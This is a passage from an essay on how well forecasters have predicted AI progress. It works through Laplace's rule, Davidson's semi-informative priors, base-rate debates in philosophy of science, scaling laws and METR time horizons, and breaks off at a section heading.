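In the same tournament, the forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored that rule, because many concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities.

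More recent forecasts about AI have had the same problem. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent, and another quarter gave more than 81 percent. Bazir reports on the website AIgazine that the figure for 2030 was 20 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year after the panel's results appeared.

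Those experts also expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a PhD student in mathematics several days. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent that month on the revised fourth tier, which is harder.

Programming forecasts became outdated even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a top score of 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent on one set of problems when the institute published the forecasts. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower.

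Forecasters have done better over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at predictions for 2025, which were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention. The participants leaned towards early dates for human-level AI, with a median of 2030. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's test scores is apparently weak evidence of who is right about the longer term.

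### Cars, laundry and other forecasts that were too fast

Driverless cars are the best-known recent case of excessive optimism. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and by November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in US cities, according to *Fortune*. That month it paused driverless rides on freeways across the country. The technology works in many places, but it arrived years later and on a smaller scale than Musk and others in the industry promised.

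Some of the delay comes from logistics and regulation more than from the software's limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster expected driverless cars to take over nearly all ride-hailing eventually but put their share in 2027 below 7 percent, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with different regulations in each. Forecasts of when a machine will be able to do something and when people will use it can therefore err in opposite directions.

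Folding laundry is a more direct test of ability. In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by early 2022. In 2022 a research robot at the University of California, Berkeley, unusually fast for its time, still needed about two minutes per garment. The researchers also expected machines to be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and it is still unclear whether they will. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is another well-known example of predicting too much progress too soon.

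In these cases, optimists underestimated the difficulty of handling physical objects or of running a service safely in public. Pessimists mostly went wrong on tasks that a model can practise on a computer and that have checkable answers. Composing music and writing novels do not fit either pattern neatly, because a model can do the work entirely on a computer but there is no correct answer to check it against.

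### When experts now expect human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the panel that Murphy and colleagues set up answered new questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, in which year.

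The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give about a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Composers, novelists and mathematicians have mainly non-physical occupations, so this forecast is partly about creative work. It covers the work of a very good professional composer, but not of one like Schoenberg.

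AI had nearly reached one of the panel's predictions before the survey closed. The panel predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. On May 8 the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered before AI systems produced the mathematical proofs of October and November.

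Individual forecasters revise their predictions in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Experts also disagree about whether today's methods can produce general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether larger models and more data will keep bringing improvements from the question of whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. The survey is old for such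 a fast-moving subject, and "current approaches" can mean anything from the exact training methods of 2025 to deep learning in general.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts changes that many researchers are already working on as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserves "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. It treats the effects of a true shift as nearly impossible to predict, but warns against dismissing the possibility for that reason. This is close to Kelly's complaint about mythmaking, but leads to a different conclusion. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough can reasonably expect human-level AI by 2050 without knowing what a new paradigm will do, because many well-funded people are looking for something better. The date then depends on how often such searches succeed.

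### How far to trust these numbers

People who answer surveys may not be typical. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Researchers in industry, who might know more about unreleased systems, were about 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Opinions also varied a lot between groups. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

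Some published forecasts come from very few people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a table from a 2019 survey that gives 70 years for AI to write a bestselling book, based on one person's answer. In the same table, nine people estimated when there would be an even chance of human-level translation. Their answers ranged from 1 to 200 years, so the mean was 30.6 years even though the median was 10.

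Small changes in wording can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. They also gave much later dates when asked for the probability in a fixed year than when asked for the year at a fixed probability. For outperforming people at every task, they answered 34 years when asked the first way and 17 when asked the second.

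Wording matters just as much in the rules for settling a question. A Metaculus forecasting question about the Millennium Prize problems requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result after peer review. In one snapshot of the question (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. Review of a long proof can take years, so that date was partly a forecast of publication delays. On Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a couple of dozen people trading with play money at one point put the chance of success before 2027 at 29 percent. That estimate looks good now, but one lucky result from so few traders is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

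The questions closest to creativity are the vaguest. Murphy and colleagues described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 and reported a 23 percent chance of it. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, in that scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A panelist who expected the novels but not the cures had no way to say so. The institute had also asked panelists to predict which scenario the panel would choose in 2030, which is different from asking how likely the scenario is. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics objected.

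Almost all the questions with clear answers so far are about mathematics, programming and tests with an answer key. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated deep learning on such problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. They provide much less evidence about art. The 39 tasks in the surveys of AI researchers included writing a bestseller, producing a hit song and imitating Taylor Swift. A machine could do all three by following existing styles closely. None of the tasks was to start a new style that other artists would take up.

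## How much past failures should lower the odds

Researchers started trying to build human-level AI in 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2026. Forecasters can use probability theory to calculate how much these failures should lower their expectations. The result depends mostly on how hard the task looked at the start.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what to expect if you knew only that the sun had risen every day so far. Taking the share of past successes as the probability gives 100 percent after a single sunrise, which is far too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that at the start every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

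(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After three sunrises in three days, this gives 4/5. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

For AI, each year of research can count as a trial, and the arrival of human-level AI as a success. The years 1957 to 2026 make 70 failures, so the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

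71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves a chance of 10/81, or about 12 percent, that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2036.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, points out two problems with using the rule this way. First, the formula gives 1/2 before any trials, so it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Second, the result depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each month is a trial instead of each year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

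### Davidson's model

Davidson kept Laplace's idea of repeated trials with a constant, unknown chance of success, but replaced the fixed starting assumptions with four inputs:

- The **first-trial probability**, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It reflects how hard the task seemed before anyone tried it.
- The **number of virtual successes**, v, determines how firmly one holds to that first estimate. With a higher number, each failure lowers the estimate less.
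- The **regime start-time** is the date from which failures count. Failures before it are supposed to reveal very little about the chances afterwards.
- The **trial definition** specifies what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a certain increase in compute.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(1/f + n/v)

Suppose f is 1/100. The table shows how the number of virtual successes affects the estimate:

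| Virtual successes | Next-trial chance after 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson found the first row too jumpy, because fifty failures are no great surprise to someone who expected success about once in a hundred tries. The last row seemed too stubborn. He mostly used one virtual success, which simplifies the formula to 1/(1/f + n). By the same cancellation as before, the chance of success within the next m years is

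m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2. If f is 1/300, the chance of success within the first 299 years is 50%.

### Do the years before deep learning count?

Kelly's remark that earlier paradigms "have already failed" bears on when this model should start counting failures. Someone who thinks those failures are evidence about deep learning should start in 1956, while someone who thinks deep learning is a fresh attempt should start in about 2012, which leaves only 14 failures by the end of 2026. The table gives the chance of human-level AI within the following ten years.

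| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, the earlier paradigms cut the odds by more than two thirds. With f at 1/300, they hardly lower the odds, because anyone who expected the work to take centuries would not be surprised by 56 years of failure. By 2012, those years had lowered the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/356, compared with a drop from 1/2 to 1/58 under Laplace's rule.

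The table uses the same first-trial probability for both start dates, which is debatable. Someone who starts counting in 2012 because deep learning is different might also think that researchers in 2012, with far better computers and more data, had a better chance in their first year than researchers in 1957. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 and the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/50 raises the ten-year figure from 2.6 to 14 percent. Changing only the start date, which ignores the old failures, raises it to 3.1 percent, and changing only the first-trial probability raises it to 7.8 percent. The old failures therefore lower the ten-year figure more when the first-trial probability is higher.

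Starting the count much earlier lowers the odds only modestly. Davidson considered a start in 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always tried to save themselves work. He gave ancient years less weight because technology changed slowly then, so the whole period before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials. With f at 1/300, this lowered the 2020 estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to about 3 percent.

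Past failures could also support the stronger claim that the goal is impossible. Davidson tried starting with a 20 percent belief that human-level AI can never exist. If it is possible and f is 1/10, the chance of 64 failures in a row is only about 12.3 percent, so the failures up to 2020 raise the belief in impossibility to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.123) = 0.67

If f is 1/300, the chance of 64 failures is 82 percent, and the probability of impossibility rises only to 23 percent. The decades after 1957 therefore gave optimists such as Simon and Newell much more reason to revise their views than they gave a sceptic who had always expected a long wait.

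### Choosing a reference class

Since so much depends on f, Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes, or sets of past cases comparable to human-level AI:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he adjusted for that and got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
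- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and allowed for faster technical progress in modern times. This suggested a value below 1/130.
- **Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If all of them had a high chance of success each year, the model would predict far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. This suggested a value below 1/100.
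- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts had found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

Davidson gave the first class the most weight and the conjectures the least, although the data on conjectures were the best. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give much lower odds. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, stresses that the choice of classes greatly affects the results.

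Choosing "failed AI paradigms" as the reference class decides much of the answer in advance, because the class includes only paradigms that failed. Davidson's first class has the opposite bias, since its members were chosen for their success.

### Davidson's results

Davidson also defined trials by the amount of effort. One version counts percentage increases in the total years of work by AI researchers, and another counts increases in the compute used for the largest AI system. In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he converts these trials into ordinary years. He treated 4 percent annual growth in the number of researchers as typical of a scientific field and counted it as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, so each year counted as nearly three trials.

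Davidson needed a bolder assumption to convert compute into trials. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, while the total amount of research roughly doubled. Davidson inferred that a 1 percent increase in research was equivalent to about a 5 percent increase in compute. One trial was therefore a 20 percent increase in compute, and a doubling of compute counted as nearly four trials.

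These were his estimates, in 2021, of the chance of human-level AI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combination includes some initial weight on the possibility that human-level AI can never be built. For 2100, Davidson's central estimate was 20 percent.

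Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 were a reason not to go above about 15 percent for 2036, but could not justify going below 5 percent. A lower figure would require believing that the task was extremely hard to begin with, or evidence from outside the model. He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if no such machine appeared by the end of 2025. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 were more optimistic, and their median answers imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. They could consider what AI systems could already do, which Davidson deliberately ignored.

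### Objections to the model

Past attempts to build human-level AI did not all have the same chance of success. A team in 1957 had almost no chance, however clever it was, because its computer was far too small. A steady rate of success can also change quickly. In the reference class of mathematical conjectures, a yearly chance of 1 in 170 would have been a poor guide to 2026, when AI systems settled several famous conjectures within months.

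Davidson accepted that assuming a constant chance of success is unrealistic but argued that the assumption matters less than it seems to. He built another model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. When he set both models to give the same chance of success over the first hundred years, their annual chances differed by less than a factor of two after about fifty years.

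That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Suppose someone knows that human-level AI still needs three independent breakthroughs, and that researchers have sought each of them since 1956. Laplace's rule gave each a 20 percent chance by 2036, as seen from 2020, so the chance of getting all three was

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1 percent. A sceptic who can name the missing pieces, and show that progress on one does not help with the others, therefore has a much stronger argument than one who only points to seventy years of failure.

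The growth of compute makes the forecast less certain in both directions. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of compute. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Faster growth means more trials in the coming years, but also more that have already failed.

The model's goal, human-level AI, is also broader than creativity. Davidson defined it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If composing and proving theorems are cognitive tasks, such programs could do them as well as the best humans. A machine that produces great creative work should therefore be at least as likely as human-level AI, and could come sooner. This does not follow under Kelly's definition of creativity, which excludes anything we know to be the result of an algorithm.

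### Counting paradigms instead of years

The argument from failed paradigms seems to call for counting paradigms rather than years. Writers disagree about how many there have been, and Laplace's rule gives very different odds for the next one depending on how the count is made:

| Way of counting | Failures | Successes | Chance for the next paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI as one paradigm | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
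| Heuristic search and expert systems separately | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The same two, plus neural networks in the 1960s and the 1990s | 4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Symbolic AI as a failure, neural networks as a success | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The same history supports estimates from 17 to 50 percent. A lower first-trial probability narrows the range, but the number of earlier failures then hardly matters. If a new paradigm starts with a 1 in 20 chance, one earlier failure lowers this to 4.8 percent and four lower it to 4.2 percent.

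Neural networks are hard to classify as either a failure or a success. Counting them as two failures treats the early history of deep learning as evidence against deep learning. If they count as a success, the calculation assumes what it is meant to estimate, unless "success" means something easier than human-level AI, such as reliable translation. By that standard, heuristic search also succeeded, because it worked for chess.

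The failed paradigms are not independent trials. Philosophers who study arguments from past failure warn of a "turnover fallacy". A long list of discarded theories may come from one unstable area of science while theories in other areas survive. Heuristic search, expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc all relied on people to write down what the program should know. If that shared weakness stopped them, they are closer to one failure than to four.

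### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference for decades. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. It included the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and the theory that a substance called the ether carried light. The argument that scientists will probably reject today's successful theories too is called the pessimistic induction.

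Many realists disputed the history. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the conclusion would not follow even if the history was right, because the argument does not account for the base rate, the share of all candidate theories that are true.

Suppose that scientists once had 1,000 candidate theories, of which 50 were true. All the true ones were successful, and so were 10 percent of the false ones. Then 50 true theories and 95 false ones succeeded, so about two thirds of the successful theories were false, even though success was a good sign of truth. Now suppose that half of today's 1,000 candidates are true. At the same success rates, 500 true theories and 50 false ones succeed, so only 9 percent of the successful theories are false. We cannot tell from Laudan's list which situation we are in. For that we would need to know how often false theories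 succeed.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, applied this criticism to both sides. Realists who argue from success also need a base rate, and Magnus and Callender thought this explains why the two camps keep talking past each other. They distinguished "wholesale" arguments about science in general from "retail" arguments about particular theories, and suggested that the distinction helps identify which debates are worth having.

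Henderson (2017) defended the realists in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objecting that the base-rate criticism treats theories as random draws from a population, which the realist's argument does not do. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) raises another dispute about reference classes, arguing that the critics have the wrong population in mind because realists are defending only well-established theories.

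In AI, early results correspond to success, and the ability to reach the final goal corresponds to truth. The failed paradigms show that promising results have often come from approaches that could not reach that goal. How much this should count against deep learning depends on how often such approaches produce results as good as deep learning's, and none of the earlier ones came close. Logic Theorist proved theorems that *Principia Mathematica* had already proved, whereas the conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026 had not been proved by anyone.

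The comparison between failed AI paradigms and false scientific theories is only an analogy. An approach to AI that fails on one generation of computers may work on the next, whereas a false theory stays false. A paradigm can also be useful without being true. The analogy still supports the retail method of judging each approach by its own obstacles.

### What partial successes add

In Davidson's model, 1957 and 2026 both count simply as failures, because neither year produced human-level AI. Counting failed paradigms is just as crude, because an approach that achieved nothing counts the same as one that beat the world chess champion.

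Bayes' rule can account for partial successes. It multiplies the odds that an approach can reach its goal by how much more likely a result would be if the approach could reach the goal than if it could not. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives deep learning a 10 percent chance of producing great creative work, or odds of 1 to 9. They then learn that AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, and judge this to be four times as likely if deep learning can reach that goal. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. Someone who thinks mathematics has little to do with art would use a ratio close to one and hardly change their estimate.

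The ratio should also depend on how an approach achieved its successes. Each expert system needed its own rules, so success with one subject did little to make the next one easier. Davidson's calculation with three missing breakthroughs assumes that earlier successes don't make later ones any easier. Even if researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 necessary parts, it would treat the last three as no easier than before, and he called this assumption of independence aggressive. The assumption suits deep learning poorly, because much the same training procedure has worked for photographs, translation, Go and mathematics. Each of these successes is some evidence about the next, and a tally of failed paradigms leaves that evidence out.

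## What trends in deep learning do and do not predict

Critics could object that counting each success of deep learning as evidence about the next commits the first-step fallacy, which treats early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. Hubert Dreyfus saw this fallacy in researchers who counted every improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress towards full intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

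Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies the objection to deep learning. The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence, such as skill at chess, lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something much bigger. Mitchell thinks people who see a machine do one amazing thing often assume the field is much further along than it is. Like Dreyfus, she names common sense as the obstacle they overlook. She adds that a neural network can learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that produce right answers for the wrong reasons, so a high score on a reading comprehension test may not mean that a machine understands what it reads.

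The monkey comparison is persuasive because trees are known to stop far short of the moon, but it is not known where deep learning will stop, or whether it will. The fallacy is a good reason not to treat progress as guaranteed, though it does not show that progress will end. Showing that would require examining what each trend measures and what has kept it going.

### The scaling law for loss

The best-measured trend is the fall in loss. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their loss measures how badly they predict the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

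L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the loss on text the model has not seen.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some of language is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist will give the next character.
- **N** is the number of adjustable connection strengths, or parameters, so A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- **D** is the number of tokens in the training text, so B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data.
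- **A, B, a and b** are constants that the researchers chose to fit their measurements.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814

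or about 1.81. The larger model needs roughly a hundred times as much compute, and for that price the avoidable part of the loss falls by half.

Perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same thing more intuitively. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of 6.9, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The larger model has a perplexity of 6.1.

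In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit and got different constants, including a value of 1.82 for E. Their version gives 1.97 for the first model and 1.89 for the second. The two formulas differ by 0.04 for the first model, which DeepMind built, and by 0.07 for the larger one. They differ most on the lower limit, which nobody can observe directly. The formula has been a reliable guide for planning the next training run, but it is a curve fitted to one kind of network trained in one way on one mixture of text.

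### Why a smooth curve does not show which abilities appear

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are routine. A model could become much better at algebra with hardly any effect on its loss, because only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on algebra.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed abilities that they called emergent. These abilities appeared only in larger models, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller ones. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

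Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and counts as right only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, a steady improvement on single digits looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
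|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A graph of the second column stays flat and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill grew gradually. This partly explains the jump but makes it only slightly easier to predict. People often care most about the all-or-nothing score, since a proof with one false step, for example, is invalid. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know beforehand which partial skill to measure and how good it has to be.

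In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Creative performance is even harder to predict because nobody has agreed on a component skill to track.

### The perplexity debate

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of ability and agree on limits tied to it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss:

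| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

These numbers are not comparable with those from DeepMind's formula, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code rather than on ordinary text.

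Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. They could be in chemistry, music or an area no one currently tests. He also thinks that as the loss approaches its unknown lower limit, ever smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, a flattening loss curve would not show whether those gains were slowing.

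Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 work with colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws famous, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On December 4 he published Anthropic's figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

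IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which shows how much that leaves out. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

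Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing their perplexity, so the two men disagree more about policy than about the facts. The history of OpenAI's models supports both of them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Loss began falling quickly again with GPT-5.3. Loss was therefore a poor measure of progress up to GPT-5.2, but it would also have been a mistake to conclude by 2025 that pretraining was exhausted.

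### Time horizons and FrontierMath

Other trends come from measuring performance on tasks directly. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and pays skilled people to do most of them too. One task is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

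METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of completing a task to the time people need for it. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

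Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these later estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added longer tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

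A forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to about 4,000 hours two years later, or two years of full-time work. A doubling time of seven months leads to about 430 hours, or eleven weeks. The two extrapolations differ only in which years of METR's data are taken as typical.

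The pace of progress can change for reasons that don't appear in graphs of past results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check this very well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

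*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark and finds a similar growth rate, with a doubling time of 4.8 months, but quite different horizons. It puts GPT-4 at 24 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, compared with METR's 4 minutes and 12 hours. It relies on a language model to estimate how long people would need for the tasks. METR mostly timed people, but as of early 2026 it had done so for only five of its 31 longest tasks. The evidence that horizons are growing exponentially is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

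Scores in mathematics rose even faster. The fourth tier of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks, and the best score was about 5 percent when the tier was released in July 2025. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent fourteen months later and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can't measure further progress because every better model will get nearly the same score, so the trend line ends and researchers need a harder test.

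### What checkable tasks leave out

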